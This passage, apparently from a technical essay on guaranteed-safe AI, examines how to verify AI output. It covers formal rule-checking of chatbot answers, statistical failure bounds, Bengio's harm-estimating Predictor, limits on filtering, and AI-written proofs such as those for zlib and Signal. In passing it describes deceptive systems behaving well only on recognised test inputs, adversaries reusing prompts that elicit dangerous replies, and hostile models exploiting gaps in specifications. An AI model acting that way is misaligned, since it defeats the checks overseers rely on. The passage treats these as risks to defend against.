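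Predicting the average effect perfectly would not be enough either. An answer that helps 9,999 readers out of 10,000 and kills the other one has an excellent average effect, but its death rate is 100 times a limit of one in a million. Averages also become stable only when cases are fairly independent, and an assistant that uses the same misleading phrase in a million conversations can mislead many people at once.

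Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models in general that a model can and should include uncertainty about itself, which then weakens the guarantee accordingly. In the dosage example, suppose the developer has a narrower model that puts the risk at 0.5 per million, comfortably within the limit. The developer is 99% confident in it. If it is wrong, the earlier bound of 500 per million applies. The combined risk per million is

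$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 500 \approx 5.5,$$

which is still more than five times the limit. The answer passes only if the developer is at least 99.9% confident in the narrower model. Stating the uncertainty makes the guarantee honest, but somebody still has to justify that degree of confidence in a theory of how people read.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most interesting reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in many of the worst scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Many such plans would work through people, so the argument suggests that people can be modelled too.

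This argument has some force, because an AI that could reliably steer thousands of people would have to know a great deal about them. But steering people requires less knowledge than a guarantee does. A manipulator can watch how somebody reacts, try a different approach, or move on to a more gullible person. A verifier has to judge a reply before the assistant sends it, and be right about nearly everybody. Among people who initially opposed a policy in the contest with human persuaders, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. A political campaign would count that as a success, even though the AI failed to persuade more than half of them.

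The models in these experiments also did not need detailed knowledge of each person to be persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 percentage points on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked better, and doing so doesn't require predicting accurately how a particular person will respond.

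A future AI may still contain an excellent model of people, but the verifier could use it only if somebody had good reason to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues' doubts about interpreting accurate models of people apply here too, and they remark that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. The gate was supposed to remove the need to trust a powerful and opaque AI, but relying on this model would put one in the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct.

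Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI also have a more general reply that is harder to dismiss. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does. This seems largely right. A developer who trains a chatbot to be harmless and tests it on volunteers is also making assumptions about readers, usually without writing them down. But it follows only that rival methods cannot guarantee harmless advice either. A developer who wants to offer an assistant anyway has to promise something weaker about its text, or promise something about its actions instead.

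## Weaker assurances available for text

Promises about an assistant's text are easier to support when they don't cover its effect on the reader. A business might promise that its chatbot's statements about refunds agree with its written refund policy, or that fewer than one reply in a thousand fails an automatic check. Neither promise rules out harm, but both are useful to a customer, and mathematics can support part of each.

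### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon Web Services offers a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a policy document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. Language models first translate the document into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises, such as the customer's age, and a conclusion, such as that the customer qualifies for a discount. They do this three times, and by default the check proceeds only if all three translations agree in meaning. A solver then searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If it proves that no such case exists, the verdict is "valid".

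In one of their examples, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. This is wrong, because the visit costs $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits. The solver found this case, so the service withheld its approval. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly classified the answer as valid.

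This method checks whether the content of a text agrees with a rulebook, which a check on tool calls cannot do. It doesn't predict what the reader will do, so it needs no model of the reader. But its verdict can be wrong if the translations are wrong.

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 documents, using the rules exactly as the language models had written them. They altered some correct answers to create wrong ones and ran every example three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrong. It withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers.

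AWS has advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. The nearest figure in the paper is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100% by that measure. About one in 18 of the actual approvals was wrong.

An and colleagues chose the measure because operators want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval. A customer reading an approved answer wants to know what share of approvals are wrong, which depends on how often the chatbot itself is wrong. A third of the test answers were wrong. If only 5% of a real chatbot's answers were wrong and the service otherwise performed as it did in the test, about one approval in 160 would be wrong.

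Having people correct the rules helps. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of this work raised the number of approvals from 13, two of them wrong, to 20, all correct. But people had to settle points that the document leaves open, such as whether a passenger who takes a badly delayed flight can still claim a refund.

The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to be approved because of a mistranslation. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, the service eventually approved an answer to one of 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents.

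The solver cannot detect a mistranslation by itself. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give an example in which reversing a single comparison sign changes the meaning of a rule but not the solver's verdict. They prove that any score based only on the verdict does no better than chance at telling such pairs apart. They instead train a language model to compare the original text with its translation. It scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time, compared with about 86% for a vote among five translations.

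In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating the formal rule back into English, formalising it again and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Equivalence is evidence that the translation is faithful, but both versions can contain the same misreading. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, a back-translation check scored only 58%, where guessing would score 50%.

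Even a perfect translation covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may approve the claim. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to do any blocking.

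The solver's step is the kind of proof the 2024 definition requires. The service as a whole does not meet the definition, because language models do the translating and only tests show how reliable they are. Forms and fixed replies, like the standard reminder letter, would avoid most of the translation but leave the language model little to do.

### Bounds over a stated distribution of prompts

Where no rulebook exists, a deployer can measure how often the model fails. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying such measurements. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, which is a rule for drawing them at random, then draws prompts independently and runs the model on each. A judge, which may be a simple program or another language model, marks the replies. The number of failures gives a confidence interval for the failure rate.

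Suppose a model passes all of 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A model with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. In general, the limit after $n$ clean trials is roughly $3/n$, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The Ryanair study included only 18 statements that the service should not have approved. The exact formula gives a limit of 15% for that number, so the service's perfect score on them is weak evidence.

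The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit after 3,000 clean trials doubles to 0.2%.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the procedure to conversations that might draw out dangerous information about cybercrime or chemical and biological agents. Their method, C3LLM, generates random sequences of questions in four ways, and GPT-4o judges whether any reply is dangerous. Each interval comes from 50 conversations. If none of them fails, the interval at the confidence level they used is 0% to 7.1%, which is the best result even a perfectly safe model could get.

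Amazon's Nova Premier had that range as its median across cybercrime scenarios for two of the four ways of generating questions. DeepSeek-R1, which like Nova Premier is now an old model, had a worst median range of 72% to 94%. A lower limit of 72% establishes that random questioning of this kind usually gets a dangerous answer, but an upper limit of 7.1% is much weaker evidence of safety because it applies only to conversations generated in the same way.

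Longer conversations weaken simple bounds further, just as longer tasks do for agents. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by grouping similar parts of a conversation and modelling how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn. In experiments on six models, the observed safety exceeded the certified bounds. The tighter bounds rely on extra assumptions about how conversations develop, which may not hold for an unusual user.

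A bound can become useless when conditions change. Chaudhary and colleagues showed road images to Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather but 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

A change of users can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of the tested prompts concern medicines, and a model fails on 4% of those but on only 0.05% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 0.09%. If a pharmacy then adopts the assistant and 20% of prompts concern medicines, the overall rate rises to 0.84%, with no change to the model. People may also adapt to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

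Adversaries are a bigger problem still, because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a dangerous reply, the failure rate on random prompts is 0.01%, but 100% for somebody who finds that prompt and reuses it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a deceptive system might recognise the test inputs and behave well only on those.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a related statistical technique, conformal analysis, to calculate an upper limit on the risk that a guarded model generates unsafe text. It can also find guardrail settings that keep this risk within an acceptable level. Conformal methods assume that future cases could have come from the same sample as the calibration cases, so a change of users or an adversary undermines these methods in the same way.

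*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes one source of uncertainty, the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A language model writes a reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER explores the most probable partial replies first and multiplies their token probabilities to get the probability of each reply. A fixed checking program, called an oracle, tests whether each complete reply it reaches passes.

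Suppose replies with a total probability of 0.62 have passed, replies with a total of 0.08 have failed, and the remaining 0.30 is unexplored. The probability of a passing reply is then certainly between 0.62 and 0.92. Exploring more replies narrows the range.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models for toxic text, insecure code and leaked e-mail addresses. They counted a prompt as safe if the model's reply had at least a 90% chance of passing, which still allows one reply in ten to fail. On 300 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 and risky on 54, and the results for the rest were inconclusive. Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281. In the privacy test, they found with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts had more than a 10% chance of producing an address from a list of 3,294.

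They also examined reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the coding test, the draft code in the reasoning often passed the oracle, but the final answer was risky for 22% of those passing drafts from one model and 49% from the other. A deployer who approved answers by reading the reasoning would have missed these cases.

BEAVER produces a proof for a single prompt. But the replies in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, because the number of possible replies grows very quickly with length. The proof covers only what the oracle flags, and for toxicity the oracle was a learned classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. When the rule is an exact list of forbidden addresses, a deployer who controls the software can block any reply that contains one, which works for every prompt. BEAVER is therefore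 most useful for models with public weights, because anyone can remove such a filter from them.

Moon and Varshney call such results distributional and rank them above ordinary tests but below universal guarantees, which hold for every action a model could request. Except for BEAVER's proofs for single prompts, the methods described here are tests with error bars. They are better than tests without error bars and are good at exposing dangerous models, but they do not meet the 2024 definition because they do not model the effects of a reply.

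### A separate model that estimates harm

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has worked on a gate that does include those effects. A separate system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. For an assistant, the action would be sending a reply.

The mathematical basis is a bound that Bengio and colleagues derive in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The system starts with a collection of theories about the world and gives each a prior probability, which it updates as data $Z$ arrive. Each theory $\tau_i$ assigns its own probability of harm to an action. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. For any chosen $\delta$, the following holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$:

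$$P(\text{harm}\mid Z,\tau^*) \le \max_i \frac{P(\tau_i\mid Z)\,P(\text{harm}\mid Z,\tau_i)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}.$$

The bound holds because data generated by the true theory rarely make that theory look implausible. The chance that the theory's updated probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$.

The bound is very cautious. Suppose the true theory had a prior probability of one in a thousand and $\delta$ is 1%, so the denominator is one in 100,000. Even if the true theory has almost all of the probability after seeing the data, and the risk under that theory is one in a million, the bound is still about 10%.

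A tighter version keeps every theory whose updated probability is above a cut-off slightly smaller than $\delta P(\tau^*)$ and uses their highest estimate of harm as the bound. If all their estimates are one in a million or less, the bound is too. But a theory with a probability of only one in 50,000 is still kept, and if it predicts that harm is certain, the software blocks the action.

These results require the true theory to be in the collection with a prior probability above zero. Nobody knows this probability, so the deployer has to assume a lower limit for it. If the data are also independent draws from a fixed distribution, standard Bayesian theory implies that the system's belief converges on the true theory or on others that make the same predictions. For an assistant, the collection would have to include a correct theory of how readers respond to text, which nobody can currently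 write down.

The theorem also takes the harmful event as given, so the deployer, a regulator or some public process would have to define harm, including the baseline for comparison, and choose the threshold.

LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which a large neural network, the Predictor, approximates this kind of reasoning. It learns from natural-language statements paired with information about their source, so it can treat a claim as something somebody wrote and not automatically as a fact. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how it would serve as a guardrail. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the surrounding software would query the Predictor about likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, which should leave it with no incentive to steer events.

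*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument for this design, proving that under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that allows more than a set amount of harm under guarded use. To be dangerous, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among networks at the start of training and that training does not directly encourage them.

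The conclusion depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and on the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, which the paper supports with arguments but does not prove. The result also covers only dangers that arise inside the Predictor, so somebody could still use an honest Predictor as part of a harmful agent.

Checking a trained Predictor's estimates would be hard at the low probabilities that matter. Confirming a risk of one in a million would again take about three million approved replies with no harm. The tester would also have to learn what happened to each reader, and many people who follow bad advice never report the result.

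The 2024 definition allows a distribution over world models, so the ideal Bayesian system could meet it. A neural network that approximates such a system meets the definition only if someone can bound the approximation error. The theorem about the Predictor partly addresses a different problem, the risk of a network that systematically hides danger. Progress on that problem would matter a great deal for powerful agents, but a deployer could not use it to predict how many people will misread an answer about painkillers.

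### Limits on filtering text by meaning

Blocking replies above a harm threshold is a form of filtering, and there are theoretical limits on how well any filter can judge meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) assume that a language model can follow arbitrary instructions, including programs. On that assumption, they argue, whether a text has a forbidden meaning is undecidable, so no procedure can answer correctly in every case. They also argue that permitted replies can add up to forbidden information, so a filter that judges each reply separately cannot limit what somebody learns in total.

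Undecidability rules out a filter that is always right, but it still allows a guarantee from one that errs only by blocking harmless text. The thermostat model had the same weakness. For text, though, a filter cautious enough to be sound might block most of what people want from an assistant.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no prompt filter with limited computing time can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones for some language models. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally intractable. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot ensure safety.

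The theorem shows only that models of this kind exist, and a filter may still stop nearly all ordinary misuse. But anyone who wants a guarantee against adversaries has to show that their own model is not of this kind. The result about prompts also depends on the filter having less computing time than the model. A filter as powerful as the model might avoid that limit, but it would require running a second large model on every request.

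Neither paper's argument applies to a filter that ignores meaning, such as one that blocks exact matches with a list of account numbers.

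## Delivering proved code instead of acting directly

A program, unlike a letter, has an exact meaning that software can analyze. A developer can therefore have the model deliver a program, with a proof that it meets a stated requirement, instead of acting directly. A proof checker, a small piece of conventional software, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker rejects the proof, nobody runs the program.

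The checker can be small because checking a proof is mechanical and far easier than finding one, which may take ingenuity and thousands of failed attempts. Language models' hallucinations are fairly harmless here because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for these models.

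### Proof-carrying code and its descendants

This arrangement dates from 1996, when George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code as a way to let applications safely install packet filters in an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. A packet filter is a small program that decides which network messages an application receives, and a faulty one in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Under their scheme, the kernel has a published safety rule, and whoever supplies a filter attaches a proof that its machine code obeys the rule. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the filter at full speed.

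The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the filter. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, either the proof no longer holds for it and the kernel rejects it, or the proof still holds and the altered filter still obeys the rule. The same reasoning applies when a language model supplies the filter instead of a human.

Eric Drexler proposed a looser division of labour for advanced AI in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), where some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose which to carry out. No single system has to be trusted both to invent a plan and to approve it. But the critics can also be AI models, and may make the same mistakes as the proposers. A proof checker is much easier to trust because it applies fixed rules, but it can only check statements that somebody has written in mathematics.

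### The invoice script, step by step

The accounts assistant's script can go through the whole procedure. The owner first states the requirement in ordinary words: add up this month's invoices, write the total to one file, and touch nothing else.

Somebody then turns the requirement into a formal specification. Suppose the folder holds $n$ invoices for the amounts $a_1, \dots, a_n$, in pence. The precondition, which describes the inputs the script has to handle, is that there are at most 10,000 invoices, that no two have the same invoice number, and that each amount is a whole number of pence between zero and £1 million. The postcondition describes what must be true when the script finishes:

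$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i,\qquad R\subseteq I,\qquad W\subseteq\{f\},\qquad N=\varnothing .$$

Here $r$ is the total in the results file $f$, $R$ is the set of data files the script reads, $I$ is the set of files in the invoice folder, $W$ is the set of files the script changes, and $N$ is the set of network connections it opens.

The specification also needs a rule for inputs that break the precondition, such as a damaged invoice. For these inputs, the script should write an error message instead of a total. The specification must forbid the error message for all other inputs, because otherwise a script that always reported an error would pass.

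The model may draft all this, but the owner or their representative has to read the few lines and agree that they capture the request.

The model next writes the code and the proof. The obvious program reads the invoices one at a time and keeps a running total $t$. The proof shows that after $i$ invoices,

$$t=\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_j .$$

Before the script reads anything, both sides are zero. Each new invoice adds the same amount to both sides, so the equation stays true. After the last invoice, $i=n$ and $t$ is the required total. The precondition also ensures that the total can't overflow, because ten thousand invoices of £1 million each come to $10^{12}$ pence, and a 64-bit integer can hold up to about $9.2\times10^{18}$.

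Suppose the model tries to guard against duplicate scans by skipping any invoice with the same supplier and amount as an earlier one. If every invoice in the test folder is different, the script passes its tests. But when a cleaner charges £120 twice in one month, the script counts only one bill. At the second bill, the right-hand side of the equation rises by 12,000 pence while $t$ does not change. The statement that the script returns the true sum is therefore false, so it has no valid proof, and the checker will reject every submission until the model fixes the code.

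Once the checker accepts a proof, the firm can deploy the script. The computer has to run exactly the version that passed, which software can ensure by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the checked version. If the model later edits the script, even just to tidy it up, the new version needs its own check.

If the specification mentioned only the total, a script that added up the invoices and then deleted them would pass.

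The mathematical version of the program used in the proof must also match the program that runs. A model translating the program into mathematics could get it subtly wrong. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) instead use conventional tools to translate Rust code into Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). They take the specification from existing libraries of formal definitions and use two AI provers to work on the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar procedure for the company's own cryptographic library, where the specifications come from the published standards for each algorithm.

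### Large proofs in 2026

A script that adds up invoices is an easy case for proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that, until recently, proofs about substantial software took experts years, even for seL4, an operating-system kernel of only about 8,700 lines of C. AI has greatly reduced that time.

An early sign was lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported in March that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted the library from C. The new version passed zlib's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

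That property is useful because a compressor shouldn't corrupt files. But a program that stored its input unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't show that the files get any smaller. It also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send a malformed one.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kirancodes tested lean-zip against such attacks. Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, Anthropic's language model, would not give up early on learning that the code was proved. Claude then ran 105 million automatically generated inputs through the program in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no theorem covered.

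Most important software already exists, and nobody is going to rewrite all of it in Lean. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied formal verification to existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they hold even if the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, made a mistake.

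The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, or running programs on vast numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its fuzz tests gave the researchers an easy source of specifications. Each test has an entry point, which is code that passes an input to some part of a library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that they hold for every input up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a negligible share of them.

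The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers built into the code). This rules out a large class of security flaws, but not wrong answers, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude proved the more demanding property that the code follows the published standard for the format.

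*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that total for 123 libraries. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that ratio, a program with ten million instructions would need about 330 million lines, nearly twice Claude's total. Reusing proofs about shared components across programs should lower the ratio, but complicated interactions between components could raise it.

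Trying to prove code safe can also reveal bugs, even if the proof is never completed. The attempt to prove the libraries safe exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Anthropic (2026) lists this flaw as medium severity on its public vulnerability dashboard.

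The main limitation is that the proofs are for RISC-V processors and musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a larger version, glibc, according to Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, but 316 in the version that glibc selected on Leip's x86 machine.

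Leip describes a proof that covers a complete program on x86 with glibc, from launch to exit. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published the proof about six weeks after starting the project. It assumes, among other things, that the program runs on one specific processor, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, though it limits what the program may do before crashing. These assumptions are sensible for a first result, but a firm relying on the proof would have to make sure that its own computers satisfy them.

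### The Signal proofs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app's encryption, that go well beyond not crashing. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent drafts specifications under human guidance and a team of other agents writes the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, confirms that it establishes the approved specification, so the proving agents can't quietly replace a difficult statement with an easier one.

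The proofs cover the handshake where two phones agree on their first shared key, and the procedure that keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth. They show that the handshake keeps the key secret and that people are talking to who they think they are. They also show forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

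Some of the proofs are symbolic and others are computational. A symbolic proof assumes that the encryption is unbreakable and shows that an attacker who controls the network still cannot get around it. A computational proof lets the attacker try to break the encryption with limited computing power, and shows that success would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. No checker can confirm that the problem is hard, so that assumption remains part of the trusted base.

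Earlier proofs about messaging protocols generally concerned the design, but a programming error can make even a well-designed protocol insecure in practice. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. In their announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) emphasise that the result extends down to machine instructions. Those instructions are for 64-bit ARM processors, which nearly all smartphones use, so this result is closer to everyday conditions than the RISC-V proofs are.

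The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read them all, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs. People do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe the processor, about one line for every 250 lines of proof. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged only 1% of the codebase for closer human review, according to the DeepMind account quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). If that means 1% of everything the agents wrote, it is still about 65,000 lines.

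The project took four weeks, according to the Wired report that Schneier quotes. It found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be proved to meet their specifications. This is good evidence that the specifications have some content, since the flawed versions would have passed an empty specification.

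EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a test program built around one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal. The headline "Signal verified" would therefore overstate the result. The proofs also can't protect somebody whose phone has spyware that reads messages off the screen.

### Benchmark scores

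These projects show what well-funded teams can do when they fit months of computing and expert supervision into a few weeks. Benchmarks are a better guide to how often an ordinary request succeeds.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025), probably the largest test of verified code generation, contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must produce code with a proof that a checker accepts. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. This order is unsurprising because Dafny and Verus, which are tools for writing verified programs, pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires the author to supply more of the steps.

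Those scores are more than a year old, and models capable of the Signal proofs would surely do much better in Lean. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in March, ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend and fully proved 52 theorems about it. De Moura wrote none of the code.

The vericoding tasks also leave out writing the formal specification, which now seems to be the harder step. Tolmach and Klaus cite 2026 results on how well AI turns informal or existing material into formal statements. One agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean that were well formed 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. Frontier models' formal descriptions of real software systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the code. A system that writes its own specification and then proves its code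 meets it can therefore pass the checker and still deliver the wrong program, which is why DeepMind had people approve the specifications.

### What a general-purpose model gains, and where the pattern runs out

A general-purpose model can use nearly all of its abilities for this work. It can talk to the owner about what the script should do, recognise an unusual invoice format, recall an obscure algorithm and find a clever proof. None of these abilities has to be trustworthy. The same Lean kernel can check a compression library and a messaging protocol, so one well-tested piece of software supports guarantees across many subjects. Using several kernels adds protection, because a disagreement between them can expose a bug in one (Lean, 2026).

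Having a model deliver proved code is about as close as guaranteed-safe AI has come to making an untrusted general-purpose system useful. As long as the checker is sound, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the model becomes more capable, whereas a human reviewer might miss a flaw that a clever model had hidden. A hostile model can still exploit whatever the specification leaves open, for instance by writing a script that gives the right total but takes a week to run.

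A proof also doesn't make a program's purpose acceptable. For example, ransomware could be proved to encrypt its victim's files correctly. Under the 2024 definition, a specification should reflect the risks society accepts, but a user's description of the program they want usually doesn't. A provider could add general rules, such as allowing a program to change only the files its user has selected. That would stop much ransomware but do little about a program designed to track somebody's movements.

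The pattern best suits requests whose specification already exists or is easy to write. Cryptography has published standards, a translated program must match the original, and almost any program should avoid crashing. For a one-off job, such as renaming the holiday photos in a folder, stating every requirement formally may take longer than checking the results by eye, though a general rule that the program must not delete anything would still be useful.

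Other requests are for programs that nobody can fully specify. Suppose the owner asks for a program that sorts customers' complaints by urgency. A verifier could prove that the program never loses a complaint and puts each one in exactly one pile. But no formula defines urgency, so a program that put a report of a gas leak in the least urgent pile could still pass verification. Similarly, a verifier might prove that a website keeps customers' addresses private, but not that customers will find it easy to use.

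Much of what people ask an assistant for, such as the debtor's letter or a conversation about whether to change careers, isn't a program. If the owner asks why sales fell in March, the assistant can deliver proved code that calculates the fall correctly, but the explanation is still prose.

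## Delivering checked plans

A verifier can check the accounts assistant's heating schedule before anyone uses it, even though the schedule isn't a program either. The same goes for a robot's task plan or control policy. Each check needs a model of a process outside the computer, such as the cooling of the office.

### How a validator checks a plan

Planning researchers usually describe such processes in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A second file gives the starting state and the goal.

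A validator is a program that steps through a proposed plan, testing each action's preconditions against the current state and applying the action's effects to get the next state. It rejects the plan if a precondition fails, the plan passes through a forbidden state, or the final state does not satisfy the goal.

Suppose the office has a boiler and a pump that circulates the water. The boiler may start only while the pump is running, because otherwise it could overheat. At 20:00 the office is at 19 degrees. In the worst case it is −5 outside and the building loses heat at $k = 0.1$ per hour. With the boiler on, the office warms by at least 3 degrees an hour until the thermostat holds it at 19. The schedule must never let the office fall below 5 degrees, and the goal is at least 17 degrees at 08:00. The assistant proposes three actions:

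| Time | Action | Precondition | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Stop the boiler | Boiler on | Passes, and the office starts to cool |
| 20:15 | Stop the pump | Boiler off | Passes |
| 04:00 | Start the boiler | Pump running | Fails, because the pump is off |

The assistant repairs the plan by starting the pump at 03:55. The validator then gets past 04:00, when the office is at

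$$-5 + 24e^{-0.1\times 8} \approx 5.8$$

degrees or more. Four hours of heating bring it to at least 17.8, so the plan passes.

The validator also has to check what happens between actions. If the pump and boiler started an hour later, every precondition would still hold, but the office temperature could fall below 5 degrees at about 04:45. Classical planning software would miss this because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, it works only with true-or-false variables. Extensions of PDDL can represent numbers and continuous change.

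A validator can check a plan without a reference answer. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), for example, which trains language models on planning problems, counts any plan as correct if it passes the validator VAL, since one problem can have many valid plans. When a task asks for the lowest-cost plan, *ProtoReasoning* also compares the plan's cost with the best that the planner Fast Downward can find.

### Language models with planners

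A planner searches for a valid plan by itself, so its plans are correct by construction relative to the PDDL files. The language model writes those files. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), VAL gives the model error messages with line numbers. Fast Downward then returns either a plan or a report on why it found none, such as a list of actions whose preconditions can never hold. The model revises its files and tries again.

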